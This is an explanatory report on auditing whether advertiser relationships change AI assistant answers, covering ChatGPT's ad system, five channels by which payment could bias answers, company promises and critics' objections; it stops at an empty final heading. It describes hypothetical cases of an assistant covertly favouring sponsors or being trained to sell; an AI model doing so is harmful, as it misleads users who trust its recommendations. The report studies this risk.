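# Auditing whether advertiser relationships change AI assistant answers

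## How ads reach chatbot conversations and how payment could reach the answers

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. It carried no ads until February 2026, when OpenAI began selling ads that appear next to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI promises that these ads do not influence the answers, a promise it calls answer independence. Other companies make similar promises, and answer independence here refers to those promises too.

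Auditing such a promise means checking from outside the company whether brands that pay for ads fare better in the answers than they would have without paying. An assistant builds each answer from several inputs, and payment could influence any of them, so this section begins with how an answer and an ad come to appear on the same screen.

### One question, one ad

Suppose someone on the free plan asks ChatGPT for help picking a mattress, an example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. The software first assembles the model's input. Besides the question, which is only a small part, the input includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and, if the user allows it, material from past chats.

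For a shopping question, the assistant often also queries a search index or product catalogue and adds the pages or listings it finds to the model's input, a step called retrieval. Some of the catalogue may come from product feeds, which are files merchants supply listing their goods and prices. The model then writes its reply, called the organic answer to distinguish it from any ad. The term comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

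A second system searches for an ad while the chat model is still writing. Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described it in a post of 21 October 2026, which Osmundson (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The ad system has its own models and code, and its choice does not feed back into the answer. A slow or broken ad system does not hold up the reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson cautions that this is OpenAI's account of its own systems and not independent evidence.

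The ad system centers on another language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator. It summarizes the conversation and writes its own search queries. In the engineers' example, retold in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator may then search for shoes suited to a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. The system retrieves candidate ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. It may also return no ad, which the engineers count as a success.

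Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, compared the pricing to a second-price auction in an interview for AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. In a standard second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the placement is worth to them. OpenAI also weighs relevance, so a high bid can lose to an ad that suits the user better. Awan added that popularity with consumers can help a poorer advertiser beat a richer one. This matters for an audit because popular brands will tend to appear in both the ads and the answers even if neither affects the other.

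The winning ad appears below the answer in an ad unit, a labelled and visually separate box. The box contains the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link to a landing page, according to the advertisers' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ad can be unrelated to the answer above it. Awan gave the example of a discount on hiking shoes that reaches the user days later, during a chat about a work email.

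A company's ad-serving log records which ads its system considered, chose and showed for each request. Advertisers on ChatGPT receive less detailed data, such as total views and clicks. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, has told them not to expect reports on the prompts behind their ads, according to Search Engine Journal.

The ad system constantly receives information from the conversation because it needs that information to match ads. Answer independence concerns information or influence passing the other way, from the ad system to the answers. The firewall is the technical and organisational separation meant to prevent this.

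### Where the ads run

OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, but not for accounts whose stated or predicted age is under 18. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts have no ads. Free users can also turn ads off in return for lower usage limits, according to the users' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not show ads in temporary chats or near sensitive topics such as personal health and politics.

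OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads directly to a small group of advertisers, who paid per thousand views. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced a self-serve Ads Manager, still in beta, and bidding per click. OpenAI chose Canada, Australia and New Zealand for its first pilots abroad, and by 11 August ads had also reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's latest figures, in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October), are 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers to date, and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

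Some newer ad formats no longer sit below an answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads that ChatGPT can show while it generates an image. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an ad and start a chat with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The agent's messages are advertising by design, so a test of answer independence has to exclude them.

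Google has gone further in placing ads close to the text. In May 2025 it began testing ads in the United States in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In late October 2026 it announced that it was extending them to ten more countries, including Australia, Canada and India, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow before the end of the year. Google says the ads appear "directly within or alongside" the responses, labelled "Sponsored" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads*). Users in the United States now also see ads on follow-up questions. Google can match an ad to the AI's response as well as to the question (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads*). It also plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers (Business Today, *Google’s Search growth slips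 to 12%*). If it does, an auditor will have to decide sentence by sentence which parts of an answer are unpaid.

Business Standard reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that there were no plans for ads in Google's separate Gemini app. In May, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found no official documentation of paid ads in the Gemini app or in xAI's assistant, Grok. Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below the organic response, and an "ad voice" introduces each one by explaining how it relates to the conversation. Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads across its platforms, but its official pages disclosed no paid placement within the assistant's replies. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. This inventory was seven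 months old by December 2026, and ad practices may have changed since, particularly for Copilot, Meta AI and Grok.

Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented service that auctions space inside the generated text. Academics have designed such auctions, including one in which advertisers bid over the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Without an open market of this kind, any influence on answers would have to be less visible.

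### Five channels

A channel here means a route by which an advertiser's payment could affect an answer. Five are worth distinguishing because they differ in how fast they would act and how many people they would reach. Describing a channel does not imply that anyone is using it.

The most direct route is ad text in the model's input. If the text of a mattress ad is in the same input as the user's question, the model can draw on it when answering. The effect would begin with the next reply and would normally stay within that conversation. ChatGPT leaves on-screen ads out of the chat model's input by default, but a user can bring an ad into the chat by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence the responses about the ad. It also says that later chats can refer back to that conversation if the user has the relevant setting on, so the ad's text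 may have some effect after the conversation ends.

A company could also add an instruction to the system prompt to favour sponsors, for example by preferring mattresses whose makers advertise when several would suit the user. This would work even with no ad on the screen. The instruction would take effect as soon as the company deployed the new prompt, and it would affect every conversation that used it, which might mean all users or only those in one country, on one plan or with one kind of question. The company could remove it just as quickly, so a test that found no favouritism in March would be weak evidence about April.

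Payment could also reach the answers through the material that the assistant looks up. If a company let payment raise a shop's rank in the index, the answers would change even though the model and its instructions stayed the same. The change would take effect as fast as the index refreshes, probably within hours or days. It would affect every user whose question draws on the altered listings, such as someone asking about mattresses, but not someone asking about Roman history. A company could also favour advertisers unintentionally. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that OpenAI runs ads from product feeds. If a company let the same feeds fill gaps in the catalogue behind its organic answers, advertisers would do better in those answers because they had sent in fuller data. Small changes at this stage can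 matter. Qiu and Mei cite work by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents were sensitive to a product's position and favoured products endorsed by the platform, and in which market share shifted when sellers changed their descriptions.

Brands also try to influence chatbot answers without paying the assistant's maker. This practice is called generative engine optimisation, and it is the successor to optimising pages for Google's rankings. GetMint, a French start-up that offers this service, says it has 100 clients and 90 rules for writing pages that chatbots will favour, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. Qiu and Mei distinguish this steering by third parties from paid advertising, and both from a platform's preference for its own products. All three can have similar visible effects on an answer, but only paid advertising bears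 on the promise to keep advertisers out of the answers.

Training would change answers more slowly but affect more people. Developers adjust a model by giving it examples and by rewarding replies that score well on some goal. If the examples came from conversations already influenced by ads, or if replies were rewarded for clicks or advertising income, the model could come to favour replies that make money, and an inspector would find neither ad text nor an instruction. The change would take weeks or months to appear, because it would arrive with the next version of the model. It would then affect everyone who used that version, including subscribers on ad-free plans, and switching off the ads would not undo it. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. But by Awan's account its ad system uses models that predict clicks and conversions, so commercial signals of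 this sort exist inside the company. An auditor would want to know whether those signals stay within the ad system.

Product decisions by staff are the slowest and most diffuse channel. Staff decide how readily the assistant offers to compare products, how long its answers run and which subjects are too sensitive for ads. Someone who knows that shopping conversations earn money may make these decisions differently, even without favouring any one brand. The effects would build up over months or years and reach every user. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, told a conference in November 2026 that the company's ad partners would like it to do certain things "that we just can't", as quoted in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He offered this as a sign of restraint, but it also confirms that the company faces pressure from advertisers.

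### What the promise covers, and what to compare

The claim "Ads do not influence answers" can be true of one channel and false of another. If the mattress ad never enters the model's input and the ad system runs separately, as OpenAI describes, the claim is true of the ad on the screen. But if the chat model's last round of training rewarded conversations that ended in a click on an ad, advertising has still influenced that same reply through training. Conversely, a model whose training was free of advertising influence can lean towards a brand because the user has just shared that brand's ad with it.

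OpenAI's engineering post addresses whether ad selection can affect the reply, but not whether advertiser relationships can affect it through training or staff decisions. OpenAI makes a broader claim to users, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses. That claim covers only what advertisers can do, so it does not rule out that OpenAI might change responses itself with ad revenue in mind.

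The quantity that an audit is after is recommendation skew, the amount by which answers favour advertisers beyond what they would do if those brands had not paid. Qiu and Mei write commercial influence in general as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation or situation, π the commercial intervention and ∅ its absence. The "do" marks a deliberate change, rather than an observed pattern. In a made-up example, if a mattress brand appeared in 30 of 100 answers with the intervention and 24 of 100 without it, the skew would be six percentage points.

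The second probability is harder to estimate because the auditor needs answers from a world in which nobody paid. When the ad text is in the model's input, researchers can easily get such answers by asking the same question with and without the ad, a method known as counterfactual prompting. On the live service, they can run sock puppet accounts, which imitate users and record what appears. The company can set up an ad holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who see no ads, and compare their answers with everyone else's. But if both groups use the same model, a holdout will miss any bias introduced in training, and so will a comparison of free accounts with paid ones. Finding no difference doesn't confirm the promise either, since the comparison may have been too small to detect one. Confirming it requires an equivalence test, a statistical test that can support the claim that an effect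 is smaller than a stated bound.

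## The companies' case that ads and answers are kept apart

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued against selling answers in October 2025, three months before the company announced any ads. In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen told him that he had found nearly every hotel on a summer trip through GPT-5 and that OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Altman replied that taking payment to put a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for people's relationship with ChatGPT. He thought a booking fee was "probably okay" if ChatGPT showed the hotel it ranked highest and OpenAI took the same cut from any hotel.

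Altman also contrasted ChatGPT with Google. In his view, search ads depend on Google doing badly, because nobody would need to buy a place above the results if the results already gave the best answer. He thought users trusted ChatGPT so much because they believed it was at least trying to give them the best answer, even though it made mistakes.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), by Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, sets out five principles for advertising. Under "answer independence" she wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." She added that OpenAI optimises answers to be most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled. Another principle puts user trust and experience above revenue and rules out optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. In a post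 on X, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, Sam Altman wrote, "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

The technical argument is that the chat model can't be influenced by ads it doesn't see. OpenAI tells users that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, which by default cannot see them. Asad Awan, the head of its ads product, said on the OpenAI Podcast (*The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026) that if a user asks ChatGPT about an ad on the screen, it will reply that it doesn't know, unless the user has pressed the button that shares the ad. He also said that answers must be independent of ads in "how the models are trained", a wider commitment than any in the written principles.

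OpenAI promises neutrality when a user shares an ad with ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026) reports Simo's example of a user who asks about ads from two companies. The model might call one good and the other "not really good". Simo accepted that some brands would hate this.

The way ads are displayed also supports the companies' case. Ads appear in a labelled box below the answer, so users can discount them as advertising, and OpenAI's ad policies bar ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice. Users can also pay for a plan without ads, which OpenAI has promised always to offer. The company says that going ad-free does not change how ChatGPT answers.

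The commercial argument is probably the strongest. OpenAI sells subscriptions and business services as well as ads, and it wants people to share their most personal information with an assistant. If users caught it selling recommendations, it could lose much more than the ad income. Awan said the company is "in the business of trust" and that his team prioritizes user trust, then user value, then advertiser value, then revenue. Simo told Heath that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever". But the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught, because a slight bias that nobody detects would not reduce users' trust.

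### How OpenAI matches ads, and when

Advertisers on ChatGPT bid for views or clicks, or have OpenAI aim their ads at people likely to buy. They can also supply "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. OpenAI tells them that the hints help match ads to conversations but don't guarantee placement. None of these options lets an advertiser buy a mention in the answer. However, OpenAI has become more explicit about the role of money in choosing the ad. In February it said that it would show the most relevant ad first and did not mention bids, but it now tells advertisers that its auction weighs both relevance and bids.

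Secondary sites often add the reassurance that ad matching happens after the answer is generated. chatgptads-info.pages.dev's *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* (2026), for example, attributes this claim to OpenAI's policy documents. OpenAI's principles, ad help pages and ad policies contain no such statement. The closest is Awan's remark on the podcast that OpenAI adds ads "downstream" of the model. In October 2026, however, OpenAI's engineers said that the search for an ad begins while the chat model is still writing. The visual ads that OpenAI is testing also appear before ChatGPT has finished the image.

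Whether an ad is chosen before or after the answer matters less than these sites suggest. The protection comes from keeping the ad out of the model's input, which OpenAI claims to do. If the ad's text never reaches the model, choosing it before the answer is harmless. Even an ad chosen afterwards could influence the next reply if the software added it to the conversation.

### Microsoft's connecting sentence

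Microsoft ties its ads more closely to the conversation, using an "ad voice" to introduce each one in Copilot. According to Qiu and Mei, who summarised official documents as of May 2026, Copilot uses the whole conversation within a session to trigger an ad. As a hypothetical example, if someone has been planning a weekend in Wales, the ad voice might mention the rainy forecast when introducing a waterproof jacket.

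The connecting sentence helps users see why the ad is there, but the software that writes it needs both the ad and at least some of the conversation. Microsoft's promise of separation is therefore mainly about position on the screen. An auditor would also need to know whether the model that writes the answers writes the connecting sentence, and whether that sentence stays in the conversation when the user asks a follow-up. Qiu and Mei's summary doesn't settle either question. It includes OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence answers but no equivalent from Microsoft, although Microsoft may have made one elsewhere.

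### Shopping results and checkout fees

OpenAI makes separate promises about the products ChatGPT lists in reply to a shopping question. When it introduced these listings in April 2025, they were not paid ads and OpenAI took no commission on sales, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search*. Five months later, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some merchants without leaving the chat, and it charged those merchants a small fee on each completed purchase.

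OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes product results as "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". It says that the fee merchants pay does not influence these results and that Instant Checkout items get no preference. But it also says that when several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT considers price, availability, quality, whether the merchant is the primary seller "and whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

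These statements are compatible if ChatGPT chooses the product first and the seller second. OpenAI said the checkout factor was meant to improve the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat is convenient. But a merchant had to accept the fee to get the feature, so if two shops offered the same running shoe at the same price, the one that paid OpenAI could come first. Altman's hotel example doesn't have this problem because every hotel pays the same cut, whereas a shop outside Instant Checkout paid nothing. The fee is not an ad, so the ranking rule doesn't break the promise about ads, but it is a published case of a paying relationship that can help a seller.

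OpenAI has since pulled back from Instant Checkout. In March 2026, it said in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that the feature had lacked flexibility and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported that the developer documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

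OpenAI's current promise about shopping results is uncertain because two versions of its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* have circulated, and it is unclear which is newer. In one, OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects products independently and that no OpenAI partnership influences the results. In the other, OpenAI says only that product results "are not ads" and refers readers to an explanation of how it selects products and merchants. That wording does not rule out influence from a partnership that involves no ads.

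Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, makes a narrower promise. According to Qiu and Mei, it says that an algorithm ranks its product listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

### The promise, clause by clause

OpenAI's main statements rule out different things. The help page's assurance covers only what advertisers do, and Altman's statement covers only payments for influence. Both would still be true if OpenAI's staff tuned ChatGPT to offer product comparisons more often because these attract ads that advertisers pay more for. Only "Ads do not influence the answers" could rule this out, and only if "ads" means the advertising business as well as the individual ads on the screen. The clause about separate, labelled ads covers whether users can recognise ads, not how ChatGPT produces the answer.

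The table sets OpenAI's closest statement beside each of the five channels through which payment could reach an answer.

| Channel | OpenAI's closest statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ad text in the model's input | The model cannot see an ad unless the user shares it | Whether a shared ad sways later chats that refer back to it |
| Instructions in the system prompt | OpenAI will not accept money to influence answers | A preference that OpenAI adopts for its own commercial reasons |
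| Retrieval | Product results are unsponsored, and checkout fees do not influence them | The use of checkout status to rank sellers, and any product data that ads and answers share |
| Training | Answers are independent in "how the models are trained" (Awan) | Which user behaviour counts as a sign of a helpful answer |
| Staff decisions | User trust comes before revenue | Who decides when the two conflict, and who checks |

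OpenAI covers the first channel best, with a specific factual claim about what the model receives. Its position on training is harder to judge, because Awan's remark is explicit but brief and the written principle does not say what counts as helpful. Staff who treated a purchase as a sign that an answer had helped could train the model to sell while believing they were making it useful. OpenAI has not said that it does this, but its principles do not rule it out.

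### The April 2026 change to the placement rules

A company can change its rules once the money matters. The podcast's host asked Awan whether OpenAI would still want to keep the model separate from ads in ten years, with a whole division in charge of ad revenue. Awan answered that OpenAI's incentive to be the best at earning trust would keep it from gradually weakening that separation, and that announcing the principles early gave staff a standard for judging later changes.

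In January and February, OpenAI announced that ads were not eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, which the changelog of its *Ad policies* (2026) describes as "a more precise approach". The policies still bar ads from conversations about urgent legal jeopardy, serious financial hardship, or a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Under these rules, an ad could probably appear near a general question about how dental insurance works, but should not appear near a message about a parent's cancer.

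OpenAI has also begun to let approved American advertisers promote health insurance, hospitals, mortgages and personal loans, among other things, and since August it has let licensed American lawyers advertise too. Search Engine Journal reported that SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it ran in July, slightly above the 25.94% for all its prompts. These prompts were commercial queries, not personal health conversations, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

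When OpenAI updated its February announcement on 11 August, it left the old wording in place, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought the rule was stricter than it was. The help page for users is closer to current practice. It uses "personal health" where the announcement had "health", and it no longer mentions regulated topics.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism publicly, but its own posts support a fair reply. In the February post, the sentence about sensitive topics begins "During our test", and OpenAI goes on to say that it will expand as its safeguards mature. The list at the end of things that "will always remain true" includes independent answers but not the placement limits. OpenAI also recorded the April change in a public changelog. The episode is therefore poor evidence that answers have changed. It does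 show that a published assurance can become outdated without being corrected. The changelog also covers only the rules for ads, so OpenAI could change how ChatGPT writes its answers without recording it there.

### Published evidence and outside audits

The closest thing to published evidence is one sentence from March 2026, in which OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics, low dismissal rates of ads" and improving relevance in the American pilot. OpenAI gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust. Even full figures would be evidence about users' confidence rather than the answers, since a bias too small for users to notice would not reduce their trust.

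No company appears to have published a comparison of its assistant's answers with and without advertising, or to have commissioned an outside audit of its promise. OpenAI may have run such tests privately, but it mentions none in its principles, help pages or ad policies. The review process in the policies covers advertisers, their ads and landing pages, and the conversations where the ads appear, but includes no check on the organic answer. Qiu and Mei's summary of what Microsoft, Google and Perplexity have documented mentions no audit either.

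OpenAI describes internal checks. Awan said that staff across the company debated the principles in "hundreds of roundtables", and that teams now test proposed changes against the principles. The only outside review he mentioned covers a different area, OpenAI's definitions of sensitive topics, which the company shares with external partners.

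## The critics' case that the promise cannot be relied on

OpenAI's leading critics doubt its promise that advertisers won't change ChatGPT's answers, though they don't claim to have caught an advertiser doing so. They argue that once advertisers pay, pressure on the answers will grow, whatever the company promises today. They also argue that users can't tell whether a company keeps its promise, because they can't see how it trains its models or runs its systems.

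Either argument could be right without the other. A company that does not want to sell its answers may still be unable to prove that to its users, and one under heavy pressure from advertisers could still earn trust if outsiders could inspect everything it did.

### Why critics expect pressure on the answers

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years at OpenAI on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried that later ads might not follow OpenAI's principles, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She expected the first ads to follow those principles, and she did not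 object to ads as such.

The June 2026 post *Advertising Will Change AI*, written by dfewer for CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet policy and public interest law, describes the advertiser as a second customer, and "the one with the real money". dfewer argues that a company that sells ads grows by improving what it offers advertisers, while the service only has to stay good enough that users don't leave. dfewer expects this to change what staff measure and reward, and points out that Google has put search and ads under the same senior leadership.

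Critics argue that advertising can influence an assistant even if nobody sells recommendations. *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's February 2026 post promising to keep its assistant free of ads, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits. With ads, another consideration is whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic adds that even ads kept apart from the answers give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend chatting, although the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI's principles rule out optimising for time spent, but Anthropic expects such boundaries to blur once ads become part of revenue targets.

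Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument. It competes with OpenAI, makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and ran Super Bowl commercials with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". Hitzig made much the same argument about OpenAI as she was leaving the company, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's good faith. Anthropic also concedes that transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems, and that it may change its mind, in which case it promises to explain why.

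OpenAI's record gives the incentive argument partial support. In 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Internal documents obtained by The Information later projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI turned to ads. It loosened its placement rules within three months of launching them. By September, an American pilot let companies that buy ads through Amazon place them in ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*). These changes concern whether, where and through whom OpenAI sells ads, and are not evidence that it has changed ChatGPT's answers. Altman has maintained his separate objection to selling answers.

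The NYU centre doubted that advertisers would settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in the conversation. It quoted Simo's remark in January that users might soon be able to question an ad directly. Users can now do this through "Ask ChatGPT" and Sponsored Agents, but in both cases they choose to engage with the ad, so neither feature hides advertising in an ordinary answer.

There is also thin evidence of pressure on the answers themselves. In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI staff had discussed giving sponsored information "preferential treatment" in ChatGPT's responses, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). In an example retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*, a question about mascara might bring up a Sephora ad. The story relied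 on unnamed sources, and OpenAI confirmed only that it was exploring ads. Staff had reportedly also discussed a notice telling users that results included sponsored ones, so the plan may not have been covert. About three weeks after the report, OpenAI announced ads that are separate from the answer. If the discussions took place, someone at the company saw the appeal of the idea, but the company was able to turn it down.

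### How far search and social media are a guide

Most of the critics argue from history. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, point to Google in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from ads since 2001, and ads typically bring in 80% to 90% of its revenue. Schneier and Sanders think its search engine now serves the company better than its users. They complain about low-quality pages, spam sites that exist only to send shoppers to Amazon, and paid placements that can be impossible to tell from organic results.

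Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent: it told early users they would control their data and vote on its policies, and later backed away from both. The NYU centre cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that found Facebook kept allowing fraudulent ads, and ads that harmed younger users' mental health, after it knew about the harm. Both the centre and dfewer use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "enshittification" for the pattern where a platform first serves its users, then its business customers, and finally its shareholders at everyone else's expense.

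These examples support a narrower conclusion than the critics draw. They show companies funded by ads adding more of them, making them harder to recognise and weakening promises about privacy. None shows a company secretly selling advertisers places in its organic results, which would be the closest equivalent to breaking answer independence. Much of the junk in Google's results comes from outsiders who game the rankings without paying Google. That is also the problem in a long-running study of product-review searches that dfewer cites, in which search engines struggled against pages written to rank well. Google may have had too little reason to clean up its results, but that is different from favouring its advertisers.

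The comparison with search holds up best on the quantity of ads, which are spreading through AI conversations much as they spread through search pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* that on 6 November 2026, sponsored carousels of phones and phone cases followed two turns of a single conversation in Google's AI Mode. Advertisers in the United States cannot opt out of these placements.

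A search engine offers several links to compare, while an assistant often gives one reply. Schneier and Sanders liken this to the difference between reading a textbook and talking to its author. They cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomised trials, which found AI models as good as humans at shifting people's attitudes and behaviour. These differences affect how much harm a biased answer could do, but they don't make a company more likely to bias one.

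OpenAI faces more competition than Google does. An American court has ruled Google a monopolist, whereas someone unhappy with ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini fairly easily. That should discourage OpenAI from letting advertising make its answers worse, provided its users can tell when this happens.

### Why users cannot check for themselves

A slightly biased recommendation looks like any other, so it is harder to notice than a page crowded with ads. Schneier and Sanders ask readers to imagine planning a holiday with an AI agent that suggests a particular hotel chain. The chain may suit the traveller best, or it may pay the agent's maker for every mention, and the reply could be identical in both cases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that labels on the ads don't help with this. Without access to the training data or to fine-tuning (later training that adjusts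 how a model behaves), users cannot check whether OpenAI has tweaked the answers to favour a product. An assistant can also show bias by leaving out a brand, as dfewer notes, and a user has little chance of spotting the omission.

Menghua Wu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yujia Bao of the consulting firm Accenture gave more technical reasons in *Advertising in AI systems* (2025), before ChatGPT carried any ads. They thought commercial forces would inevitably reshape what AI systems tell people. They distinguished static ads, which stand apart from the answer and look the same to everyone, from generative ads, where sponsored material goes into the model's input and shapes the reply. With a generative ad, a new shoe company could pay to have its product discussed among the established brands when a user asks for the best running shoes under $100.

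A regulator can keep a copy of a static ad and check its claims, but a model's replies vary with chance and with the wording of the question, so an investigator may never be able to reproduce the one that broke the rules. Checking facts is not enough either, because a reply can promote a sponsor without containing anything false. Wu and Bao add that it was not yet clear how best to measure commercial bias.

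ChatGPT's ads are much closer to the static kind, but one of Wu and Bao's warnings could still apply to them. If developers train a model on conversations that contain unmarked sponsored material, the model may keep favouring the sponsor after losing the information that the material was sponsored. In ChatGPT's case, such material would most likely come from conversations in which users choose to share an ad with the model. Users can't see whether OpenAI trains on those conversations or, if it does, how it treats them.

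These arguments mean that users cannot tell an honest company from a dishonest one, not that a company will cheat. An honest company may therefore lose users' trust as well. This seems to have happened to Perplexity, which introduced labelled ads in 2024 and said they did not influence its answers. Knobloch's *Fear of losing trust* reports that Perplexity told the Financial Times in February 2026 that it had no plans to pursue ads further. An unnamed executive explained that with ads "a user starts to doubt everything".

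Distrust was probably only part of the reason. Perplexity had already stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, saying then that it was still working out how ads should fit into its product (MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*). The executive hired to run its ads had left within nine months, and the company was struggling to make money from AI search, according to EMARKETER. EMARKETER also cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of American adults said ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. OpenAI reported that its own pilot had no effect on trust. Both findings could be right, since people may say they dislike ads but keep using the service as before.

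The knowledge argument applies to Anthropic too, because users have no better way of checking its promise that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses.

### Replies to the critics

Subscriptions create their own incentives. dfewer admits that a company funded by its users makes the most money by satisfying them "just enough to keep them paying". A subscription business also wants people to keep coming back, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". But the critics still have the stronger argument about answer independence, because an advertiser's payment gives a company a reason to prefer one mattress brand to another and a subscription fee doesn't.

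The critics' argument is weaker when they treat an ad-free product as neutral. Perplexity took no commission on sales when it launched its shopping feature in November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. But it told retailers that sharing their product data through a free merchant programme would give them "increased chances" of being recommended. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said he did not fully understand how the system steered shoppers towards particular products. Wu and Bao describe a similar arrangement in which a scientific publisher pays for an AI research assistant to favour its journals.

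Anthropic connects Claude to products from partners such as Figma and Canva, and it is interested in having Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish. Its rule is that the user, never an advertiser, must start such an interaction. The rule does not determine which shop Claude picks when someone asks for running shoes, so that choice would also be worth auditing.

Altman's main reply is that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. Perplexity made a related point in 2024, saying that subscriptions alone did not bring in enough to share with publishers (Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*). Hitzig accepts that the models are expensive to run, but she calls the choice between ads and no access a "false choice". Anthropic acknowledges that staying ad-free has trade-offs. The value of free access is a good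 reason not to ban ads, but it doesn't justify refusing an audit, since an honest ad business could still pay for the free plan while being audited.

### What the critics want

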